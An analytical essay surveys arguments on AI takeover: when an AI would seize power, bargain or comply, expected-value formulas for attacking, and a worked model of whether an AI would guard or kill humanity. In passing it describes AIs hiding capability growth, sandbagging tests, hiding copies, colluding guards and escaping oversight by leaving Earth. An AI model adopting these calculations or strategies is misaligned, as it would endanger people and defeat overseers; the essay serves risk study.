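In the example with 100 units, each unit was worth as much to the agent as the one before. Such an agent has scope-sensitive preferences, which means that twice the resources are worth about twice as much to it, without limit. An AI that wants as many digits of pi as possible might have preferences like this. Other agents have satiable preferences, which a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost completely. For example, the agent that cares only about one greenhouse has little use for anything beyond a heater and some electricity.

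Whether an agent is scope-sensitive or satiable affects how much it will risk to gain more resources. Suppose two agents each have a million units and could take another 95 from people, and neither cares about people at all. The scope-sensitive agent values *r* units at *r*. The satiable agent values them at 100 × *r*/(*r* + 1,000), so it was half satisfied at 1,000 units and is now 99.9% satisfied. If taking the 95 units has no downside for them, both agents will do it. If the attempt might lose them everything they have, the scope-sensitive agent will accept a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000, while the satiable agent will accept only about 1 in 10 million. Even if the attempt were safe, a very slight concern for people would be enough to stop the satiable agent.

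In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that we shouldn't count on an AI's preferences being satiable. A person's need for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but she may never stop wanting to make the world better, which would make her preferences as a whole insatiable. Likewise, an AI might satisfy nearly all its goals with the energy from a single power plant, but if just one goal were open-ended, it would still have a use for the rest of the universe.

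That seems right about resources nobody else is using, but it doesn't show that the AI would take what people have, because people have only a limited amount. If the open-ended goal is minor and makes each unit worth only 0.001, the 95 units are worth less than 0.1 to the AI, and even a modest concern for people could outweigh that. But if people could stop the AI from reaching the other stars, far more than 95 units would depend on them, and a modest concern might not be enough.

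Satiable preferences can also cause trouble. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers AIs with unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy. It argues that the danger is that developers might leave such an AI no better way to satisfy these preferences than getting around the developers' control, not that the AI has them at all. It proposes that developers satisfy the preferences themselves.

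### Survival, self-government and the wider universe

People want to survive, live well and govern themselves, and some also care about what becomes of the wider universe. An AI could satisfy one of these preferences and frustrate another.

| What people want | An AI with satiable preferences | An AI with scope-sensitive preferences |
|---|---|---|
| To survive and live well | Little conflict, unless it needs something they depend on | Conflict over anything they use, unless it cares about them or would lose by taking it |
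| To govern themselves | Conflict if they might switch it off or change its goals | Conflict, because they might also limit its growth or build a rival |
| To shape the wider universe | Little conflict | Conflict, even if it harms nobody |

On survival, Bales makes a related distinction between narrow and broad goals. A stock-trading system might have the narrow goal of giving advice on one trade within the next minute, or the broad goal of making as much money as possible, by any method and for as long as it can. Systems with narrow goals need few resources, so they are unlikely to stop people living good lives, although a very large number of them together could. A system with a broad enough goal could have a use for all the land and sunlight people depend on, and Yudkowsky has added that it could even have a use for the atoms in our bodies. Bales finds this chilling, but he says it is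 far from established that AI systems will have such extreme goals.

Human self-government is harder to reconcile with an AI's preferences, even satiable ones, because an AI that needs few resources may still want a lot of security. The AI with the greenhouse has no interest in politics until the local council proposes to demolish the greenhouse. If the AI is content with a 99% chance of keeping it, it might only hire a lawyer. But if it cares about every tiny increase in that chance, it has a reason to control anyone who could ever threaten the greenhouse, which in principle includes everyone.

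Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with scope-sensitive preferences would want to prevent people from building another superintelligence, since it might have to share the universe with its rival or even lose to it. It couldn't choose when people would build one, so it might act early. They also expect it to prefer plans in which others make few decisions that matter, because those plans are more reliable.

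Bales thinks people might keep their freedom if an AI were so capable that it could do all the work better itself and people posed no threat to it, since it would then gain nothing from power over them. He calls the range of abilities in which an AI can overpower people but still needs their labour or is threatened by them a Goldilocks zone, and he doesn't know whether such a zone exists. Even if an AI were beyond it, people might have no vote on the resources the AI had taken, though they could vote on anything else.

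Even an AI that harms nobody can conflict with people's preferences about the wider universe. Suppose an AI breaks no laws and takes nothing on Earth from anyone, but builds spacecraft faster than people can and claims every other star in the galaxy. Bales describes a similar future, in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People could live well and elect their own governments, but those who wanted humans to settle other worlds, or the galaxy to be left wild, would get almost nothing they had hoped for.

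How much people would lose also depends on what they want. Someone who would be happy with ten nearby stars could have them with little loss to the AI, so the two sides might agree to divide things up. But someone who thinks that twice as many flourishing worlds would be twice as good will see 1% of the galaxy as only 1% of the possible value. Many people have no opinion about distant stars, but most of them would probably object if an AI filled those stars with suffering creatures.

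### Which kinds of disempowerment would be catastrophes

Bales distinguishes three things that people might mean by human disempowerment.

- **Domination** is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over her players, but she doesn't dominate them if they agree to it and she uses it to help them improve.
- **Incapacitation** is the loss of people's ability to build good lives for themselves, by finding food and shelter, making friends and doing things they find meaningful.
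- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. Influence counts here whether people exercise it through a democracy or a single dictator does.

An AI could incapacitate, dominate or disenfranchise people without doing the other two. An AI that bought up all the farmland could incapacitate people without giving anyone an order. An AI that ruled everyone might still let them live comfortably. If people kept Earth and AI systems took the rest of the galaxy, humanity would be largely disenfranchised, but people could still lead good lives and might not be dominated.

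Bales mostly leaves open how bad each of these would be. Carlsmith counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically have. If nearly everyone permanently lost the ability to live a good life, that would meet this definition on almost any view.

Domination is harder to judge, because the ruler might be kind. Bales notes that some philosophers think it is bad to be at someone's mercy even if that person never takes advantage of it. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go might not mind a kind ruler. But people could do nothing if a permanent AI ruler became cruel or was wrong about what was good for them. That is a strong reason to count permanent domination as a catastrophe too, even if the first few centuries went well.

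People disagree most about disenfranchisement. Bales points out that a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it. He thinks it also matters whether the AI systems would build a morally good civilisation, and whether morality demands that someone put vast resources to good use. If the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered us, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence, though it wouldn't follow that we should create them. If they filled the galaxy with paperclips, anyone who cares about the billions of good lives the galaxy could have held would see a catastrophe, but someone who cares only about people alive now would not.

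Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment are fairly likely if AI systems are far more capable than humans, have very broad goals and pursue power without limit. He thinks the arguments for these assumptions are speculative and is himself sceptical about AI takeover.

### Whose preferences?

This section has so far treated humanity as if it wanted one thing. But people disagree about religion, politics and how many children to have, so we could object that no single human preference exists for an AI to violate. Researchers who try to align AI systems with "human values" face a similar difficulty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the term is notoriously imprecise, and that it is unclear how to define it well enough for a machine to follow.

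The objection shows that we can't identify a single future that humanity wants, but an outcome can go against nearly everyone's preferences even if people don't agree on an alternative. If a town can't decide whether to use a field for houses or a park, a flood that destroys the field is still bad for both sides. Similarly, nearly everyone wants to live and wants their children to live, whatever else they disagree about.

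People agree less about self-government. They argue about who should rule, and some people living under brutal governments might prefer an AI. However, many people on opposite sides want to be able to keep arguing and to change their minds later, which a permanent takeover would prevent. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) look for policy aims that people with many different moral views could support without agreeing on an ideal society.

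The objection is strongest when applied to the wider universe. Suppose someone wants the stars left untouched, and nearly everyone else wants to settle them. She will probably be disappointed whether humans or AI systems are in charge, so she might lose very little from a takeover. Someone who wants the galaxy full of happy people has more to lose, because other humans are more likely to share that aim than an AI with an arbitrary goal is. How much a person would lose from a takeover therefore depends on whether her values are closer to other people's or to the AI's.

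Human disagreement also gives us a reason to doubt that different values lead to violence. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that he doesn't fully share values with almost anyone else on Earth, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. If different values were enough to make powerful agents attack each other, history would contain far more attempts at violent takeover. This is a good objection to the idea that different values are enough. But most people need other people's work, and nobody is strong enough to defeat everyone else alone. An AI might have the same reasons to keep the peace while it was weak, and lose them as it became stronger.

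## When taking power by force beats bargaining or compliance

An AI that wants something people have could try to take it, bargain for it, or do as it is told and accept what it gets. Its choice depends on how likely it is to win a fight, how much it would gain by winning, how much it would lose by failing, and how well it could do by bargaining or obeying.

An agent that maximises expected utility will make a bid for power if

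*p* × S + (1 − *p*) × F > C

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success, and S, F and C are the values it places on success, failure and compliance. Suppose S is 1, F is 0 and C is 0.3. With a 90% chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.9, so the AI should try. With a 20% chance, an attempt is worth 0.2, so it should comply.

The decision also depends on how much the AI values success and failure. If it dislikes the lies it would have to tell so much that success is worth only 0.3 to it, a 90% chance of success is no longer enough, because the attempt is worth 0.27, less than the 0.3 it would get by not trying. If its developers would respond to a failed attempt with only mild retraining, failure might be worth 0.2. A 20% chance is then enough, because the attempt is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. Power is useful to the AI in all of these cases, but it tries to take power in only some of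 them.

### Carlsmith's conditions

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith writes that appeals to instrumental convergence often leave out this calculation, and that some of his own earlier work was too vague about it. He describes three sets of conditions for the usual kind of dangerous power-seeking, which concern the AI's agency, motivations and incentives.

The agency conditions are about planning. The AI has to be able to make and compare plans, and its behaviour at the time has to come from a plan. (A language model might be able to plan a robbery on request without its ordinary answers coming from any plan.) The AI also has to follow the plan through, which people often fail to do when they resolve to go to the gym every day. And seizing power has to be among the options it considers.

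The motivation conditions are that the AI cares at least a little about what happens in the world and that it plans far enough ahead to gain power and use it. The agent that only had to book a flight by five o'clock would usually fail the second condition.

To explain the incentive conditions, Carlsmith imagines an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million. If she succeeds, she will have lied and stolen, and she will have to live abroad under a false name. If she fails, she may have wasted an evening or she may go to prison. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Two employees who want the money equally badly could decide differently if only one of them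 loves her job.

Her employer could try to influence her decision by hiring honest people or by making the payment system harder to hack. For AI, Carlsmith calls the first approach motivation control, which shapes a system's goals, and the second option control, which shapes what it can do. He thinks researchers have focused too much on the extreme versions, where developers either trust an AI with any amount of power or assume it has the worst possible motives. Societies mostly prevent crime by combining the two approaches, for example by locking doors and teaching children that stealing is wrong.

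Carlsmith expects advanced AI systems to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, by default. Companies want systems that can run a business or manage a pension, which requires planning and caring about results. He is less sure about the time horizon, since many useful tasks are short and he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the unlimited future. Developers might still build one by accident, for example if they trained a system to avoid harm and it came to care about preventing harm centuries from now. He is much less sure whether the incentive conditions would hold, even for a superintelligent system.

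### When takeover is easy

Much of the older literature avoided this question by imagining an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could take over no matter what everyone else did. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger case, in which the AI could take over very easily and by many different routes. Then *p*, the probability of success, is close to 1, and the AI can practically ignore the value of failure. It can also choose a route that its scruples don't rule out. Its choice then depends only on whether it prefers a very easy takeover to its best alternative, and even a small use for power might be enough to make it prefer takeover.

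An AI with moral rules may find harmful actions that those rules don't cover, which researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. Even if developers manage to give an AI a firm rule against killing people, it might design a second system without one and leave the killing to that system. An AI with a rule against lying might mislead people using only true statements. If an AI has thousands of routes to power, its developers have to anticipate all of them.

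The problem becomes easier if the AI has only a few ways to take over. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the 2024 essay in which Carlsmith first set out these conditions, considers an AI that could take over only by certain methods, such as hacking data centres or deceiving people. Fairly rough training against hacking and deception might then be enough. But developers can't make a system averse to everything, because it would then be useless. One commenter on the essay agreed that systems that might fail were worth studying, but thought the central worry was whether developers would get a system's motivations right the first time it mattered.

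An AI that "could" take over might be almost certain to succeed, or it might have a substantial chance of failing. Carlsmith points out that you could perhaps rob your local drugstore and get away with it, but the chance that you wouldn't is a large part of why it's a bad idea.

He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI abilities improved extremely fast. But by then, slightly weaker AI systems would already have spent time strengthening computer security and might be watching the new one. Rival companies might also have systems nearly as good. Nobody knows how much one superintelligent system could do against a very large number of fast, slightly superhuman ones.

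Relying on AI guards creates another danger, because the guards might join the system they are guarding, or might each stop working for people without any agreement between them. The danger is greater if the systems are copies of one model, since any flaw in one copy's goals is probably in the others too. A model from another company, trained by different methods, is more likely to stay loyal. Carlsmith thinks we may well avoid a single dominant AI but will find it much harder to avoid depending on the good behaviour of AI systems as a group.

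Christiano and Wiblin compare the Hugging Face attack to an attempt of this kind. The agents were already coordinating and gaining control of computers, but they didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. In the same lectures, Christiano warns that a swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. These are one expert's judgements, and the attack is better evidence of how agents might coordinate than of whether they would want to govern anything.

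### Shulman on attacking and cooperating

The idea that a weaker AI might prefer to cooperate predates Carlsmith's essays. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) considered AI systems that are indifferent to people and have a plausible but uncertain chance of defeating them. He argued that Omohundro's drives make such systems less threatening than the analysis of very powerful ones suggests. An AI also has less reason to attack if the attack is less likely to succeed.

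These two effects reinforce each other. In the example at the start, the AI with a 90% chance of success attacks, so people face a 90% risk of losing. If better defences cut its chance to 20%, the AI prefers to comply, so the risk of losing to a deliberate attack falls to zero rather than 20%. This assumes that the AI judges its chances correctly and that compliance is worth 0.3 to it.

Shulman also suggested that if nobody can build reliably safe AI systems, developers could build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, or commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating (C) and what it would get by winning (S). Both would raise C relative to S.

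A promise to reward cooperation is useful only if the AI believes it. A company could offer an AI a share of future profits, wait until the dangerous period had passed, and then delete the AI. The AI also has no obvious way to prove that it would keep a promise to behave once it is powerful.

### Bargaining in the shadow of war

Political scientists have studied this difficulty between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states sometimes fight even though fighting destroys things. If both sides can foresee roughly how a war would end, they should be able to agree on a similar division without fighting and share what the war would have destroyed.

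Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 1 in total. If they went to war, the winner would take everything, and the AI would win with probability 0.8. Fighting would do damage worth 0.05 to the AI and 0.2 to humans. War is worth 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 to the AI and 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 to humans, so any division that gives the AI more than 0.75 but less than 1 is better than war for both sides.

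If we keep the costs the same and change only the AI's chance of winning, the range of possible deals moves:

| AI's chance of winning | AI's share under a deal | Humans' share under a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 to 1 | 0 to 0.10 |

Some deal is always available, but humans get less as the AI gets stronger. A very strong AI would probably also lose less in a war, which would reduce the humans' share further. If it were certain to win and lose nothing in the process, it would have no reason to leave them anything. This doesn't account for what would happen to people after they lost, which could make war much worse for them than getting nothing.

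The table also assumes that the AI has scope-sensitive preferences, meaning that twice the share is worth twice as much to it. If a tenth of the resources would give an AI 95% of what it could ever want, it would rather accept that tenth than fight, even with an 80% chance of winning. Humans could then keep the other nine tenths.

### Why deals break down

Now suppose the AI is growing stronger, with a 50% chance of winning a war today and an 80% chance next year. If both sides could bind themselves permanently to an equal split, both would prefer this to war, since war today is worth 0.45 to the AI and 0.3 to humans. But next year the AI could break the agreement and demand at least 0.75. Humans would then get at most 0.25, which is less than the 0.3 they expect from fighting now. So they have a reason to attack or shut down the AI while they still can. If the AI can predict this, it has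 a reason to strike first or to hide how fast it is improving.

Stronger parties sometimes break agreements with weaker ones. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States recognised the Black Hills as Sioux land. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and the government took the hills in 1877. The Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation in 1980, but this offers limited reassurance that a treaty would restrain a much stronger AI.

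Deals can also fail when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI knows it has an 80% chance, but humans think it has a 20% chance. The humans expect 0.6 from a war and won't accept less, while the AI won't accept less than 0.75. Those demands add up to 1.35, but there is only 1 to divide.

An AI that people underestimate could try to tell them how strong it is, but a weak AI would also claim to be strong, so people have little reason to believe it. It could prove its strength by showing them a secret way into their military computers, but they would then fix the flaw and the AI would lose that advantage. States have similar trouble with secret weapons, but people have centuries of experience judging the strength of armies and very little judging AI systems, which may perform badly on purpose in tests.

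Some of these problems seem easier to solve with AI than with states. Developers can sometimes inspect an AI's internal workings or run the same model thousands of times, which no government can do with a foreign leader. If researchers learned to read an AI's intentions reliably, it could make promises that people had good reason to believe, but this wouldn't help the AI decide whether to trust people.

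### Barnett's case for compromise

Matthew Barnett thinks AI systems would usually get what they want more easily through compromise than conquest. In January 2024 he argued that even a unified agent able to take over the world would probably do better to work within a system of trade, compromise and law than to try to steal everyone's property. An AI that wanted paperclips, for instance, could sell its labour and buy an enormous number of them.

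War is wasteful, and an AI that started one would give everyone else a reason to oppose it. Even other AI systems that don't care about people at all could object to one AI seizing everything. In terms of the basic comparison, Barnett claims that C is much higher than people usually assume, and that the losses and risks of a war make an attempt to take power worth less.

This argument is persuasive for a world with many agents of similar strength. The bargaining model supports it too, since there is always a deal that both sides prefer to a destructive war. But the model puts no lower limit on what the weaker side gets, so a deal could leave people with less land and food than they need to stay alive.

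Gains from trade may not give an AI enough reason to prefer bargaining to force. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because the better one's time is limited. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still spend the day operating. But an AI may be able to get around this limit by copying itself. If a man's work is worth $20 a day to an AI, and the land and electricity that support him could run copies that earn $200 a day, the AI gains more by taking those resources than by employing him. The law might forbid that, so the outcome would depend on who enforces the law.

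A defender of Barnett's view could answer that AI systems would want secure property out of self-interest. If they took everything from one group of owners, each system might wonder whether it would be next. They would also have less to gain from theft as they grew rich by lawful means. If a group of AI systems owned 99% of everything, taking the rest would increase its wealth by only about 1%, so the attempt would not be worth more than about a 1% risk of losing everything.

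I expect this argument to hold for quite a while, but it has a gap. Slave-owning societies protected contracts and property among free people for centuries without protecting slaves. AI systems might similarly respect one another's property and not ours, if they could agree on whom to exclude. Their risk of losing a conflict with us would also fall as they did more of the world's work, including policing. The outcome then depends on whether the risk of theft falls faster than the reward.

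Barnett also thinks that a peaceful takeover, in which AI systems accumulate nearly all wealth by competing fairly, would be far better than a violent one and not very bad in itself. He grants that AI systems might build a great civilisation with nobody conscious in it, but thinks they would more likely be conscious and have lives as rich as ours. People who object that humanity would still lose control of its future disagree with him about what matters, not about whether an AI would start a war.

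### Legal rights for AI systems

At present an AI can't lawfully own anything or take anyone to court, so it mostly can't use the peaceful route Barnett describes. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed giving AIs these rights. They argue that humans and misaligned AI systems would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked.

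For example, suppose peace between an AI and humans is worth 3 to each side. Attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and if both attack, each gets 1. The AI does better by attacking whether it expects peace (4 rather than 3) or an attack (1 rather than 0). If humans reason the same way, both sides attack and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have had from peace.

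As a remedy, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the rights that companies already have, those to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They argue for this to protect humans, not because AI systems may deserve it. They think a right not to suffer needless harm would do little for safety. People would gain nothing directly by respecting it, so an AI would have little reason to rely on it, whereas both sides gain from a contract.

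Small, repeated deals also reduce the need to trust promises about the distant future, because each trade gives both sides a reason to cooperate until the next. Suppose trade with humans is worth 1 unit a year to an AI, and it values each year at 90% of the year before. The whole series is then worth 10 units, so the AI should keep trading if an attack would end trade and gain it only 6.

The same sum shows how the arrangement could fail. If the AI learned to make most of what it had been buying, and trade became worth only 0.3 a year, the series would be worth 3 and the AI would do better to attack. Legal rights could also help it prepare, since an AI with a bank account can buy computers and hire people. And a legislature that grants these rights can repeal them. Salib and Goldstein's proposal seems most useful in a middle period, when AI systems are strong enough to be dangerous but still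 want things that people make. That period might be short, but it might also be when people most need the help.

### Leaving Earth

An AI might also escape human control by leaving Earth. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) argues that writers on AI conflict have tended to assume Earth is the only place worth having. Machines don't need air or mild weather. They could build factories on Mars, which has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and metals, and gradually stop depending on human industry.

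Potapov starts from a 2026 model by D. Saklakov in which humans might shut an AI down in any period. The AI can accept a one-time loss of reward to confront them and remove that risk for good. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for every period in which it runs, and values each period at 99% of the one before. Its future is then worth 100 with no risk of shutdown, but only about 9 with a 10% risk in every period. It should therefore confront humans if the loss is no more than about 91.

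If moving its factories and computers to Mars cut that risk to 0.1% per period, its future under human oversight would be worth about 91. Confrontation could then gain it only about 9. (These numbers are illustrative. Potapov's own argument is qualitative.)

The AI would have to get to Mars first, and Potapov thinks this gives it a reason to cooperate. For decades it would need precision parts from Earth, which a war would cut off. The more it cares about the distant future, the more it would lose by risking everything early on. Peace might therefore be the quickest way for it to become independent, even if it had no goodwill towards people.

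The argument is weaker once the AI no longer needs Earth, because it would then lose less in a war. Potapov answers that the AI would also have lost its main motives for war, since people would no longer control anything it depended on. That may be true of an AI that only wants to be left alone. But people could still build a rival to it, and a scope-sensitive AI would still have a use for Earth's resources even if it had plenty elsewhere.

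People might also refuse to help, because the AI would be using the parts they supplied to escape their control, as in the example of the AI whose chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%. Potapov acknowledges that humans may be unable to credibly promise continued cooperation, and that the AI may be unable to show that it won't exploit an opportunity to take over. He hopes that the prospect of early cooperation would make people less eager to strike first and give them longer to work on oversight. He puts the timescale at several decades to a century, which limits the Mars proposal to patient AI systems and rules out one that wants something done by next year.

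### Attempts with no realistic chance of success

All these arguments assume that an AI compares its options and has a reasonable idea of its chances. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* states explicitly that the attempt must have some realistic chance of success and that the AI must judge that chance fairly well. An AI that was badly wrong might attack with a 1% chance of winning because it believed the chance was 90%. Its decision would still fit the formula, but good defences wouldn't deter it unless it noticed them.

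The formula doesn't cover the misguided power-seeking that Taylor described in November 2026, because a model with that tendency may not be weighing success against compliance. If so, offering it a better deal or threatening it with worse consequences for failure would not help.

If a model like this were good at hacking, it might shut down a city's hospitals as the first step of a plan for world domination without having worked out a second step. The plan would fail, but the hospitals would still be shut. Taylor therefore wants more emphasis on option control, because restricting what a model can do works whether or not the model reasons sensibly about its goals. He adds that the same precautions might help later against systems with a realistic chance of succeeding.

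## Whether eliminating opponents costs less than controlling them

An AI strong enough to overpower humanity could keep people alive and prevent them from resisting, or it could kill them. Some people expect it to kill them, because guarding billions of people would take constant effort, while killing them would happen only once. This argument depends on how much effort each option takes, so it could be wrong even if the AI had every reason to take power.

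### Why people would count as opponents

Whatever an AI wanted, people could get in its way by switching it off, fighting it or building another AI to compete with it. In Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky considers a world where companies race to build powerful AI without taking specific precautions. He makes the familiar argument that staying switched on and controlling the world would help with almost any unintended aim. An AI could take control of the world, and so defeat humanity, without killing anyone.

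The off switch matters only while the AI runs on computers that people can reach. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to hide copies of itself early on, in places such as a solar-powered trailer in a desert, and later to build its own factories, perhaps on the sea floor. People could still attack the factories with nuclear weapons, so it would want to disarm them. The threat of a rival would last longest, because even unarmed people might one day build a second superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a group of AIs sharing power would face the same threat, since they wouldn't want to divide their resources again with a newcomer.

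Clark argues that a human veto hinders almost any settled goal. This argument relies on fewer assumptions about technology, though it comes from a preprint that may not have been peer reviewed. Suppose an AI's plans are worth 100 to it, and there is a 5% chance that people will stop it and ruin them. The veto then lowers their expected value by 5, whether the AI wants to make paperclips or write poems.

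Clark makes an exception for an AI that thinks it may have the wrong goal, or that expects people to catch its mistakes. Such an AI has a reason to keep the veto, because correction is useful to it. An AI whose goal really is human welfare would defeat its own purpose by killing everyone, but it might still take control away from the people who can switch it off.

Clark estimates very roughly that 20,000 people work at the leading AI laboratories and their regulators, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. If the AI's goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, ruining these people's lives would reduce the total by about one part in 400,000. The expected gain from escaping their supervision could easily be larger. The loss is much larger if living under an unaccountable ruler is bad for people in itself, because everyone would then be harmed.

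### The argument for elimination

For an AI with a settled goal and no concern for people, the argument goes like this:

1. As long as people are alive, they or their descendants might become able to interfere with the AI.
2. Preventing this takes some resources every year, and every year there is some chance that it will fail.
3. Killing everyone takes resources only once, and afterwards nobody is left to interfere.
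4. Over a long enough time, the yearly costs and risks of control add up to more than the cost of killing everyone.
5. An AI that cares enough about the distant future will therefore prefer to kill everyone.

A government that imprisons a rebel has to feed and guard him for decades, and he may escape. If it executes him, it no longer has to spend anything on him. Governments don't usually execute a rebel's descendants as a precaution, but an AI planning for the next million years would have to consider the threat from everyone's descendants, since any of them might learn to build a rival AI.

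Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason for an AI to prefer a quick solution, which is that a plan that takes a week leaves less time for something to go wrong than one that takes a hundred years. They use this point against people who imagine an AI slowly persuading humanity to stop having children. It also seems to favour killing people over guarding them, but neither of the two outcomes they list requires killing anyone. The AI either permanently removes humanity's ability to build competing AIs or becomes so strong that no new superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. They note that it might not manage the second if defending against some attacks always takes significant resources.

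The fourth step is the most likely to be false, because small amounts don't always add up to a large one, however many there are. Half a cake today, a quarter tomorrow, an eighth the day after and so on forever never adds up to more than one cake. The AI may also care less about later losses. Whether it loses more by controlling opponents than by eliminating them therefore depends on how the risk changes over time and how patient the AI is.

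### A worked comparison

A simple model shows how much these two things matter. (The model and its numbers are illustrative, and don't come from Clark or from Yudkowsky and Soares.)

Suppose controlling people costs an AI *c* each year. The chance that control fails in any given year is *h*, and the AI loses *L* if it does. The AI also has a discount rate *d*. With a discount rate of 5%, for example, it cares about 5% less about something a year from now than about the same thing today. The total expected cost of control, from now on, is

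(*c* + *hL*) / (*d* + *h*)

The numerator is the expected cost of one year, which is the price of the guards plus the chance of failure times the loss. Dividing by *d* alone would add up the discounted costs of all the later years. The denominator also includes *h* because the AI stops paying for control once control has failed.

Suppose *L*, the value of everything the AI has, is 1. Guarding people uses a trillionth of that each year and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year. Killing everyone carries an expected loss of 0.001, perhaps because the attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, in which case the AI loses everything.

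With a discount rate of 5%, control costs about 0.00002, a fiftieth of the cost of elimination. A far more patient AI, with a discount rate of 10⁻⁸, still gives more than a third of full weight to what happens 100 million years from now. For this AI, control costs about 0.99, because a yearly risk of one in a million is almost certain to materialize while it still cares, so it would rather kill everyone. The two options cost the same at a discount rate of about 0.1%.

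Nearly all of that 0.99 comes from the risk that control fails. If control could never fail, the patient AI would lose only 0.0001 in total by using guards, and it would prefer to keep people alive.

Suppose instead that the chance of failure starts at one in a million and halves every year, as the AI gets stronger and learns more about the people it controls. The chances for all future years add up to two in a million, so even the patient AI expects to lose less by controlling people than by eliminating them.

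| Discount rate | Control, if the yearly risk stays the same | Control, if the yearly risk halves every year | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00002 | 0.000002 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The risk can fall more slowly than that. If it is one in a million in the first year, one in two million in the second, one in three million in the third and so on, the patient AI's total is still only about 0.00012. But the risk does have to keep falling to a very low level. If it were one in a billion every year, the patient AI's total under control would be about 0.09, and it would prefer elimination again. With these numbers, a constant risk would have to be below about nine in a trillion per year for the patient AI to prefer control.

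Nobody has built anything that reliable and shown that it works. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses the similar problem of enforcing a few basic rules in distant star systems, where help would arrive too late. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guard. It accepts that perfect reliability isn't achievable today, but suggests that backups, error correction and formally verified software (software mathematically proven to meet its specification) might allow it. That may be right about the software, but a proof can't cover threats that nobody thought to put in the specification, and an AI guarding people for 100 million years would probably meet some of those.

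A failure might also take only a small part of what the AI has. If the AI could put down any revolt while losing only a millionth of what it had, and then go back to guarding people, it could tolerate a constant risk of one in a million per year. The patient AI's total loss, including the guards, would be about 0.0002. So an AI can make control worthwhile by making revolts rare or harmless, and becoming much stronger than people would help with both.

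### The exchange under Cotra's post

Commenters on Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* argued about the same comparison. Cotra argues that the most straightforward way to build extremely powerful AI, training one large model on many kinds of tasks using human feedback, would probably lead to an AI takeover. The commenters asked what would happen to people afterward.

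One of them pointed out that people might build a second AI that broke out and threatened the first, and guessed that the first would want to destroy humanity's computing abilities. Another replied that this wouldn't require extinction, because keeping people and their future AIs from being a threat seemed about as easy for a very powerful AI as vaporizing the Earth.

The first commenter wasn't sure, because the AI might need a world government to stop people building computers, or a second AI to watch over the Earth. Both seemed complicated, especially if people were also to have room for the lives they value, while killing everyone, the commenter thought, could surely take less than a day. The reply was that the AI wouldn't have to stop people building computers, because it would have so much more computing power than anyone could assemble on Earth that it could easily defeat whatever they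 built.

The first commenter agreed that a hundred soldiers would barely be a nuisance to a billion, but was less confident that the same was true of a small AI facing a large one. The commenter later added that the small AI didn't need to be a serious threat for the argument to work. Dealing with the threat only had to take notably more resources than killing everyone, and even a small amount might be many orders of magnitude more than killing would take.

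According to another reply, the AI could control humans and let them live in great wealth using a tiny portion of the solar system's resources. It could give every human several small, superintelligent police drones to watch constantly and restrain any dangerous action, and it could put controls in all computers and robots. People could still go about their business.

The first commenter replied by pointing to the length of time involved, recalling an estimate that life could continue in this universe for 10³⁶ years. In that time, someone with a mind like the mathematician Ramanujan's might work out in his head how to build another AI, share the idea and find somewhere to run it that the drones weren't watching. The AI running the drones might instead look after people only until the sun died, in about five billion years, but the commenter thought this would lose so much potential value that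 it was essentially the same as extinction.

An AI that cared only about using fewer resources would choose whichever option used less. If killing everyone used only a billionth of the patient AI's resources, it would prefer that even to perfect guards that used one ten-thousandth. But the guards would use only about one ten-thousandth more of its resources, and an AI with a modest concern for people, or some use for them, would have reason to give that up.

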